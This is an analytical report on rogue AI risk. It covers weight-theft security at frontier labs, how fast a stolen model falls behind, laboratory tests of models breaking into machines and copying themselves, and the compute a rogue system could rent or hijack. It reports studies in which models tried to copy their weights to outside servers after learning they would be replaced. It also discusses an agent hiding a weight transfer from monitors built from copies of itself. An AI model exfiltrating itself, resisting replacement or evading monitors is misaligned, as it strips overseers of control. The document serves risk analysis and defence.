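When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced stricter measures against theft of the weights. In its August 2026 risk report, the company conceded that these measures still weren't enough against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. It added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary standard.

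The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at Level 3 or slightly below. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't confirm it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". OpenAI replied that model security was a priority and that it had several layers of protection, some using AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

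Anthropic's admission is probably the most reliable of these statements, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. RAND offered its levels as a rough guide, so the ratings are approximate, and experts can disagree about whether a particular company meets a given level.

The difference between Level 3 and slightly below it matters a lot for where a rogue AI might start, because Level 3 is the standard for stopping criminal gangs, terrorists and angry employees, the thieves most likely to run a stolen model on a small amount of hardware. If Rosen is right, the companies can't yet fully rely on keeping even these people out. Most of the coverage was about China, and the difference hardly matters there because neither level is adequate against it.

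Rosen said that stronger protection for model weights would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the government should require AI companies to do more. Without such a rule, a company that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't.

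### States, criminals and employees

The most capable states have the best means of stealing a model and strong reasons to do it. US officials have disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break some encryption standards, though the officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Any intelligence agency with a store of intercepted messages would want such software. A state such as China also has its own data centres to run a stolen model.

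If such a state lost control of a model it had stolen, the rogue system would start on a great many chips, because the state is itself a large compute holder. The optimist's assumption of a small start wouldn't hold in that case. A stolen model might also be harder to control, because the state's engineers wouldn't have trained it, might know little about its faults, and would probably remove some of the developer's safeguards.

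RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on hacking, but sanctions make it hard for the country to buy large numbers of AI chips. It may therefore be able to steal a model that it could run only on a small scale. North Korea would be an outsider under the definition used here, although a far more capable one than a gang or a lone employee.

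A state that steals a model can then lose it to someone else, as has happened with hacking tools. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which according to RAND infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, used a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and then lost. If an intelligence agency guarded stolen weights no better, a criminal group could obtain a leading model that it could not have stolen from the developer.

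Easier options reduce criminals' incentive to steal weights. A gang that wants to break into company networks can download a fairly good model for free, or hijack someone else's access and let the victim pay for the computing, as the group Symantec caught was trying to do. A stolen leading model would be better, but the gang would have to move a huge file and then find expensive hardware to run it on.

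Ransom is a better motive, because an extortionist needs no AI chips. He could threaten to publish the weights unless the company paid. If it refused and he carried out the threat, the closed model would become open-weight without the testing or filtering that a developer might do before a planned release. A single thief who couldn't run the model could make it available to everyone else, including people who would deliberately set it loose.

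An employee might publish the weights out of anger or conviction, without seeking a ransom or needing great hacking skill. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the number had to fall to a few dozen or fewer. RAND's preferred compromise is to have employees work with the weights through software that lets them run experiments but makes the file hard to copy.

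### How fast a stolen copy falls behind

A stolen model doesn't improve when its developer brings out a better one. If the thief can't train a successor, his copy falls behind the frontier at the rate at which the frontier advances. Epoch AI puts this at about 14 ECI points a year, so after t months the copy is 14t/12 points behind. The best open-weight models were about 8 points behind in 2026, but they keep improving. Assuming that both figures stay the same and that the thief starts with the best model in existence:

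| Months since the theft | Stolen copy behind the frontier | Best free download behind the frontier | Stolen copy's lead over the free download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 8 points | 4.5 points |
| 6 | 7 points | 8 points | 1 point |
| 7 | 8.2 points | 8 points | about none |
| 12 | 14 points | 8 points | 6 points worse |

A perfect theft would therefore give a thief who can't train models a lead of about seven months over freely available models. After that, he could download a free model that is just as good. This is a rather small gain for breaking into one of the best-defended companies in the industry, and it supports the optimist's belief that outsiders won't stay ahead for long.

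A skilled thief could extend his lead by improving the stolen model with post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. If he gained 4 points a year this way, open-weight models would need almost ten months to catch up. He could also steal a model when it is unusually far ahead. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in hacking, so someone who stole it at its release in April 2026 would probably still have had a better hacking model that October than anyone could download.

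A thief who keeps access to a company's network can take each new model as it appears, so he isn't left with an outdated one. Intruders who stayed hidden for 14 months, as the SolarWinds hackers did, could have copied several generations of models. This again favours states, since few criminal groups could go undetected in a well-guarded network for that long.

Ageing also gives little protection against harms of a fixed difficulty, because the copy keeps the abilities it already had. Seven months may be more than enough time to cause such harms.

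### When the model is the thief

Weight theft also includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's network without permission, although neither of the known leaks happened this way. RAND's levels describe human attackers, but an AI agent that works on a company's systems is in much the same position as an employee, because it has valid credentials and its activity looks like ordinary work. The relevant standard is therefore the protection against insiders that begins at Level 3, such as requiring more than one person to approve sensitive operations. According to Rosen, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't fully reached this level.

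A model running on a company's chips doesn't automatically have permission to read the file that contains its weights. An agent that only answers customers' questions shouldn't be able to read it, but one that helps engineers maintain the servers might be able to if somebody gave it the engineers' permissions as a way to save time.

Stealing weights is harder in some ways for a model than for a human. An employee might walk out with a drive, but a model has to send the weights over the network or get a person to help. A slow connection would therefore be a particularly good defence, because the model would have to hide the transfer for days or weeks. However, companies increasingly use AI to watch for intruders. If a company used copies of the same model to monitor the network, rather than an older model it trusted, those copies might fail to report the transfer.

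An unreleased model that escaped after three months of internal use would start about 3.5 ECI points above the public frontier at the rate given above, and free models would need about ten months to catch up. After that, the escaped model would have an advantage over them only if it had improved itself or copied a newer model from the company it had left.

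## Laboratory tests of models that copy themselves onto other machines

An outsider who steals or downloads a model starts with the few chips he can rent or hijack. The system may grow larger than optimists expect if it can install working copies of itself on other people's machines. Several research groups have tested how close current models are to doing this.

To spread, a system has to find a machine, get access to it by paying or breaking in, install a model there and start it running. The new copy then has to repeat these stages on the next machine.

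If each copy makes n attempts to copy itself before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, then on average a copy produces np new ones and the gth generation contains (np)^g copies. If np is 2, the tenth generation has about 1,000 copies. If np is below 1, the population dies out. A copy with a 6% success rate needs about 17 attempts to replace itself, while one with an 81% success rate needs one or two. Researchers can estimate p from laboratory tests, at least for the targets they set up, but they learn much less about n, which depends on how quickly real defenders notice and respond.

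### RepliBench and an earlier claim from Fudan

In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which tests the parts of replication separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of a network, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running there for a long time. Its developers, Black, Stickland and colleagues, concluded that none of the leading models they tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that the models could already do many of the parts and were improving rapidly.

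The models were good at obtaining compute, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They were much worse at installing copies on it and keeping their access. Even the high scores can reflect a low success rate per attempt. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but on a measure that allowed ten attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score about 50%.

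AISI also cautioned that a model might pass a test of each stage and still fail to complete the whole task. A model that succeeds at each of five stages 80% of the time would complete all five in sequence only about a third of the time.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes two open-weight models that copied themselves without human help, although OpenAI and Google had given their own leading models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%, according to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!* The researchers gave each model a command line and told it to replicate itself. The model had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them and start a second copy on the same computer or another one in the network. In one case,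 a model tried to fix a problem by restarting the computer, which shut the model down. Air and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen2.5-32B had a 70% success rate in a follow-up study in 2025.

Commenters on AI safety forums were mostly unconvinced that the self-copying tests crossed any important line. They objected that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that the agent had ready-made scripts to run. One reviewer described the task as roughly 30 steps of routine command-line work, but credited the researchers with showing that an agent could change its plan after an error. The models also already had access to the destination, so the experiments did not test whether they could break in.

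### Breaking in and copying in a single run

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested break-ins and copying together. Air and colleagues placed each agent on a machine that held a model's files and told it to break into a second machine and install the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in total, varying the models, targets and wording of the instructions.

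The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. These are the results for the first target:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Success rate in those runs | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
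| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 25 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 37 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 85 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |

Palisade's headline figures leave out refusals. This is reasonable for open-weight models, since an outsider can remove their refusals for a few dollars. Someone using a closed model through its developer's service can't do this, so for closed models the last column is closer to what that user would get.

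Anthropic's models' scores rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Air and colleagues treat the closed models' results as a preview of what open-weight models will do when they catch up. The best open-weight models may be close, because in AISI's July tests GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. But GLM-5.2 is about six times the size of the largest Qwen model in the table, so it would be much harder to move and run.

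Installing the model was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B got full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but it found the model's files in only 26% and produced a working copy in 19%. Qwen3.6-35B took control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 13%. Better programming and system administration skills would therefore improve these results a lot, and better hacking skills only a little.

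The researchers made the break-in easy. Each target ran a simple web application with one common type of flaw and had no additional defences. The agents had to find the flaw themselves, but the researchers told them which machine to attack, as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* points out. The target also had enough hardware to run the model. An agent on the open internet would have to find weakly defended machines with expensive chips.

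Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make further copies. Starting from machines that an earlier agent had set up, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and in 6% against a third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one run in 1,000 would get past all three targets, but a real copy could keep trying until somebody stopped it.

The researchers also tested a chain of copies across rented machines in four countries. After receiving one instruction in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to machines in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody helped it during the run, although the researchers had set up each machine in advance to point to the next target. They ended the experiment after the third copy, which was still working.

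### Soft targets and heavy files

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who had no part in the study, was less worried. He told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that the results might look far less frightening in environments with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very easy to notice.

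The point about monitoring is stronger than the one about file size. Size is less of an obstacle than O'Reilly suggests, because the most successful open-weight model in the test was also the smallest. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 27 gigabytes, and quantising it would make it smaller. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent chose to download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. A company might still notice such a large download, but it looks more like ordinary work than a large transfer between two of the company's own servers does.

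Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates its results to an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In the simulation, Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. The Decoder reports that Palisade presents this as an upper limit and expects hardened defences to stop most real attempts immediately.

### A worm that borrows its victims' chips

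Palisade's agents needed a data-centre chip on every machine they took over, but most computers don't have one. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built and tested a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that could also use weaker machines. An open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU directed the worm. Whenever the worm captured a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only its agent software, which sent requests to the model on the captured GPU machines.

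An attacker would pay nothing for each additional machine, because the victims would supply the computing power. No AI company could stop the worm by closing an account.

The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, each of which they had given a common real-world weakness. The worm ran for seven days without human help, and they repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. Guan and colleagues say that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

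Earlier researchers mostly did not consider models this small a serious hacking threat. Guan and colleagues agree that such models lose track of what they are doing, repeat failed attacks and write faulty code, but they think the main problem is missing knowledge, not poor reasoning. Their software divided the work into phases, stored the worm's discoveries and gave the model technical information when it needed it.

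The results therefore depend on that software as well as on the model. Building it took specialists, who have restricted access to it, so a criminal can't get the same results just by downloading a model. But such software is easy to copy once somebody has built it, and it could make a small model much more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggest. Someone who judged outsiders only by how far their models lag behind the most capable ones would miss this.

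Traditional worms carry a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so patching those flaws stops them. Guan and colleagues' worm could try another approach when one failed. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited them. WannaCry spread widely even though a fix for its flaw had been available for months, so a worm that needs only days to use a newly published flaw would catch far more organisations unprepared.

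Every machine in the test network had a weakness, so the results don't show how the worm would perform where most machines have none it can find. The researchers also left out anything that would hide the worm, to avoid helping criminals, and left detection for further work. A security team watching this network would have had a week to notice the unhidden worm, but a criminal's version would probably be harder to spot.

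The worm also spread far more slowly than the simulated model in Palisade's work. At the simulator's rate of one doubling every 53 minutes, it would have captured all 33 machines in about four and a half hours, but it took a week to reach 20. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the simulator's figure is for Opus and the worm ran on a much smaller model. Still, the gap suggests that growth can fall far short of the theoretical maximum when targets are varied and limited in number, even when nobody tries to stop it.

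Guan and colleagues stress that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. But its copies on weaker machines can't plan once they lose contact with a GPU machine. In an office with three GPU machines, defenders could cripple the local infection by cleaning those three first, unless the remaining copies could still reach a GPU machine elsewhere.

### Anthropic's television boxes

Household devices are often easier to break into than company servers, but they can barely run a language model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, examined whether a replicating model could still use them as hosts and published its results on 12 October 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three main experiments, each on a different part of the problem.

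Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B managed this on eight of nine kinds of machine, ranging from hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. When each generation left notes for the next, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. A spreading system could therefore get better at installing itself by recording what had worked, without further training.

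For the second experiment, the researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes at about $55 each and ran Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B across all of them, since no single box had enough memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or a 300-word answer in about 17 minutes. Conventional malware can do its work within seconds, but Anthropic estimated that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours at this pace to set up a model on a new machine, and that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours.

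The third experiment tested replication across a network. Anthropic set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and gave an agent access to the first. GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its own size, on all eight machines in four out of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, too much for these machines. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested could finish the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they didn't do so effectively.

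Anthropic had left a maintenance port open on every device, with no password. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers acknowledged this made the results an upper bound and wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But Volný notes that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same port open, and that criminals used this to build Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices.

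Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, called the break-in trivial and thought "self-replicating" was something of a misnomer. He thinks AI will mostly change who does the work. The Mirai malware spread across many kinds of cameras and routers in 2016, but the people who wrote it had to adapt it to each new type of chip, which a model might do for them. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that Bailey didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated this convincingly, but that he does expect self-replicating models to arrive.

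Bailey's argument works well for the crimes that people already commit with hijacked devices, where an AI worm would mainly be cheaper, but it is less reassuring about a loss of control. Mirai could do only what it was programmed to do, and it wouldn't have become more capable if its creators had abandoned it. A copy that includes a competent model can make new plans without anyone directing it. The copies in Anthropic's experiment, though, contained only Llama 3.1 8B, which couldn't have continued the spread on its own.

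### Which systems really copied themselves

The word "self-replicating" covers very different results:

| Test | Model that did the planning | What it installed | Could the copies carry on without the first machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Several leading models | Varied by task | Tested only in parts |
| Palisade, open-weight models | Qwen | The same Qwen model | Yes, for three steps |
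| Palisade, closed models | Claude or GPT, on the developer's servers | Qwen3.5-122B | Not tested, and at best with Qwen's abilities |
| Adaptive worm | A small open-weight model | Its agent software, plus the model on GPU machines | Yes, while they could reach a captured GPU machine |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | No |

In the experiments with the highest success rates, the planning model didn't copy itself. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both ran on hardware that the new copies couldn't replace. Anthropic could have cut Opus off by closing the customer's account, leaving only the weaker Qwen copies. The developer of GLM-5.2 would be less able to stop someone running it on their own server, but police who found the server could stop the spread by switching it off.

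Palisade's open-weight runs and the adaptive worm come much closer to a system that grows by itself outside the largest compute holders. In both cases, though, the models had to be small enough to copy from one machine to another. For now, an outsider has to choose between a strong model confined to a few machines and a weaker one that can spread.

The models in all of these experiments were also acting on instructions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* emphasises that Palisade's models did not decide to reproduce on their own. This matters little if a person releases the agent on purpose, but it does matter if the model would have to start copying itself unprompted.

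There is some evidence that models might try to copy themselves onto other machines. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models access to a cluster of machines and put the models under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. In a 2024 experiment, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developer planned to replace them. These situations were artificial and the attempts were short, so they don't measure how often a model would do this in normal use.

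Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then demoted it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Rules about hacking may cover most of the danger if replication without hacking skill is fairly harmless, as the reception of the Fudan work suggests. But more of Palisade's runs failed during installation than during the break-in, and a rule that tracks only hacking would miss improvements in installation.

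### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic predicted that small models (up to about 30 billion parameters) would be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, which it measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that Anthropic expected small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards.

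The date agrees with other figures. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025. If models that fit on a consumer graphics card still trail the frontier by about a year, they should reach GLM-5.2's level around December 2026. This check is rough because, like Anthropic's method, it relies on general ability, and a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at installing software on an unfamiliar device.

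Palisade's results suggest that the date may be too late for some hardware. Qwen3.6-27B falls within Anthropic's size limit, and by May it was already breaking into a machine and installing itself there in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. Palisade had split the work between two agents and given them machines with data-centre chips, which probably explains much of the difference. A small model may therefore be able to replicate across GPU servers well before it can replicate across household electronics.

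Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, would have guessed the summer of 2027. He told Engadget that Anthropic might be right, because its staff probably know about research he can't see. The two estimates are only about half a year apart, so the difference matters little to anyone who has to prepare.

Tom's Hardware objected that even a more capable small model would be inefficient, because the television boxes in the experiment would still be painfully slow and splitting a model among them would create a lot of network traffic for defenders to notice. Memory is also an obstacle, since a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, and each box has between one and four.

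The models that fit on cheap devices today make mistakes that would ruin a long series of steps. In a test of only six prompts, Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on a small home computer, gave it a list of lights to control, and told it to refuse anything not on the list. It controlled the listed lights correctly, but then tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A version of the model four times as large wouldn't fit on the computer alongside its normal work.

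A system that copies itself slowly can still grow. On a well-monitored company server, a copy might get one or two attempts before somebody removed it, but few people ever inspect a television box. If a group of boxes ran a copy for a year and each attempt took 71 to 150 hours, the copy could make 58 to 123 attempts, and it would replace itself even if only 2% succeeded. At that success rate, replacing itself would take most of a year, leaving plenty of time for a software update or a police operation.

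Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the Anthropic researchers imagined a slow "digital slime mold" living on badly secured devices. They also mentioned a model that breaks into data centres at high speed, and one that cheats people out of credits for renting compute. The slime mould would be hard to eradicate, but even two million hijacked boxes would supply only about as much inference as 40 H100 chips. A model that got into data centres would have far more computing power, but the owners of those machines have security staff and can switch the machines off.

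## Estimates of the compute a rogue system could obtain

How much computing power an outsider could gather depends mainly on whether they pay for it or steal it, and on which model they want to run. An estimate means little unless the reader also knows how many AI chips exist and who has them.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI counts AI chips in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The H200 counts as one because it does as many operations per second as the H100, although it has more memory.

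Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take time to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owned about a quarter.

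OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so neither laboratory appears as a major owner. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic probably at least a million. Together with xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, they used less than half of the world's AI chips in operation. The rest select posts and advertisements for social media, run open-weight models, generate video, or do other work for cloud customers.

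Large holders own most of the compute that the leading laboratories don't use. Owners outside the five biggest hold 29% of the stock, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million of these, according to *Weekly*, an issue of a chip-industry newsletter, and xAI used another 600,000 to 700,000. That leaves roughly four million with smaller cloud companies and many other owners. Epoch's figures don't include chips smuggled into China.

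The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026. At that rate, a rogue system that kept the same number of chips would have the same computing power, but its share of the stock would fall by about two-thirds each year.

The largest single sites hold around a million H100-equivalents each. In September 2026, the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed it, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger site. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to hold 1.8 million H100-equivalents when it reaches 1,531 megawatts. At the same ratio, 946 megawatts would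 support about 1.1 million.

### The hardware for one copy

A model generally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up nearly 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 744 gigabytes at one byte. A standard server with eight H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, so it can hold the one-byte version with 384 gigabytes to spare.

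Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model. Quantising it further, to half a byte per weight, would shrink it to 372 gigabytes but probably make it somewhat less accurate. The table shows the cost of running one copy of each of several models for a year at late-2026 rental prices of $2.74 an hour for an H100 and $6.53 for an H200.

| Model | Size of the weights | Rented hardware | Cost per year |
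|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, one byte per weight | 27 GB | One H100 | $24,000 |
| GLM-5.2, half a byte per weight | 372 GB | Eight H100s | $192,000 |
| GLM-5.2, one byte per weight | 744 GB | Eight H200s | $458,000 |
| An invented closed model with 10 trillion parameters, one byte per weight | 10,000 GB | 160 H100s in 20 servers | $3.8 million |

The hardware to run one copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's four-country test, costs about as much as a cheap car. Running a stolen copy of a very large closed model would cost far more. The leading developers mostly don't publish the sizes of their models, so the last row is a guess at that cost.

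The 20 servers in the last row probably wouldn't need an expensive network. One participant in an online debate about rogue AI worked through a similar case, in which each server holds a twentieth of the model, does its part of the calculation for a token (a word or part of a word), and passes about 32 kilobytes to the next server. At one gigabyte per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the connection could carry the data for about 30,000 tokens a second. If the servers processed half that many, each would be working at roughly a quarter of its theoretical maximum, which is a respectable rate. A slower connection or a model with a different design could make performance much worse, and the participant called one gigabyte per second borderline.

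### How many agents a server can run

A server that holds one copy of a model can run many agents at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and when it serves a single agent, it spends most of its time doing this. The chip can use the same weights for other agents in the same step, so producing one token for each of dozens of agents takes hardly longer than producing one token for a single agent, until the chip reaches the limit of its computing power.

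Memory also limits the number of agents, because the server has to store a record of each agent's conversation. If each record took four gigabytes (an invented figure), the 384 gigabytes left over on the H200 server would support 96 agents.

In 2026, a call-centre consultancy rented a server with four H200s and ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on it, with 48 to 64 agents reviewing code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*. On the firm's usual mix of coding work, the server generated at most 213 tokens a second. Shared among 64 agents, that is about 3.3 tokens a second each, or 150 words a minute.

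This was much slower than the chips can run on simpler work, because agents mostly read. In the consultancy's logs, its agents read about 1,000 tokens for every one they wrote, mostly rereading their own earlier conversation. Estimates of how much agent work a chip can do will therefore be too high if they are based only on how fast it can generate text.

### Renting with $100 million a year

If a chip costs p dollars an hour and somebody has B dollars a year to spend, the number of chips he can keep running all year is

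N = B / (p × 8,760)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Take a budget of $100 million. At $2.50 an hour, it would rent about 4,600 chips, or 570 servers of eight. That was a reasonable price for an H100 in early 2026. IntuitionLabs reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Prices have since risen further:

| Chip and type of price | Price per hour | Chips for $100 million a year | Eight-chip servers |
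|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | 4,200 | 520 |
| H100, Nebius list price | $4.50 | 2,500 | 320 |
| H200, SpaceX's asking price for a very large cluster | $5.00 | 2,300 | 285 |
| H200, Nebius list price | $5.40 | 2,100 | 265 |
| H200, completed rentals | $6.53 | 1,750 | 220 |

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the October figure and a median advertised rate of $3.53. The list prices are from Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports the transaction price and the SpaceX offer, which was for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had reportedly decided not to keep.

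At $100 million a year, an outsider could rent between 1,700 and 4,200 H100-equivalents. Even the higher number is only 0.02% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Running GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight would mean paying the H200 price, which gets about 220 servers. At 50 agents per server, the outsider could run about 11,000 agents around the clock. The figure of 50 is optimistic because it comes from the consultancy's test of what is probably a smaller model, although that test used half as many chips.

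A rogue system with a fixed income could also rent fewer chips when prices rose. H200 rental rates went up 160% during 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so the same money rented only 38% as many chips. In the spring, the system might have struggled to find any to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

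Instead of renting chips, an agent can pay by the token to use an open-weight model that someone else is running. The consultancy's server cost $441 a day at the full price, while DeepSeek would have charged $184 to $223 for the same work. On those figures, $100 million would go about 2 to 2.4 times as far. The company running the model could read the agent's requests and block it, but the agent could then switch to another company offering the same model, which might not be possible with a closed model. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) cites September listings in which 18 to 22 companies offered the same popular open-weight models.

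### Where the money might come from

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, gives some idea of what a criminal system could earn. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. An income of $100 million would have been about an eighth of the 2024 total. US prosecutors say LockBit, for years the most active ransomware group, took at least $500 million between 2019 and 2024, or a little over $100 million a year. A rogue AI with $100 million to spend on chips would therefore have to be about as successful as LockBit and have no other expenses. LockBit also relied on many human partners, who kept most of the money.

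Fraud brings in much more money. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. Even if a single rogue system took all of that money, the system could rent only about 690,000 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each, or 3.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. That is less than half of what OpenAI was using at that time, and a buyer that large would push up the price long before it spent all its money. Crime therefore seems unable to pay for a fleet that rivals a leading laboratory's.

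A rogue system needs far less money just to keep running. An eight-chip H200 server costs $458,000 a year, so each of 50 agents on it would have to bring in about $25 a day. Ordinary, legal online work would probably make little profit, because anyone can download the same open-weight model and offer the same work, and this competition should push the price down towards the cost of running the model. To earn more, the system would have to find something its competitors couldn't or wouldn't do. Crime is the obvious candidate, but it would make the system much more likely to attract police attention.

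A stolen closed model could earn more than an open-weight one, because fewer people would have anything as good. But its developer would be selling similar work, so a thief would have to charge less than the developer while hiding which model he was running.

### What 1.8 million television boxes add up to

Hijacked devices cost the hijacker nothing to run. Cybernews reports that the Kimwolf botnet included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. Its traffic briefly pushed it above Google on a chart of the most popular websites.

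In Anthropic's test, 15 television boxes together ran Gemma 4 26B at 0.39 tokens a second. If all 1.8 million Kimwolf devices worked in groups of 15 at that speed, the 120,000 groups would generate a total of about 47,000 tokens a second.

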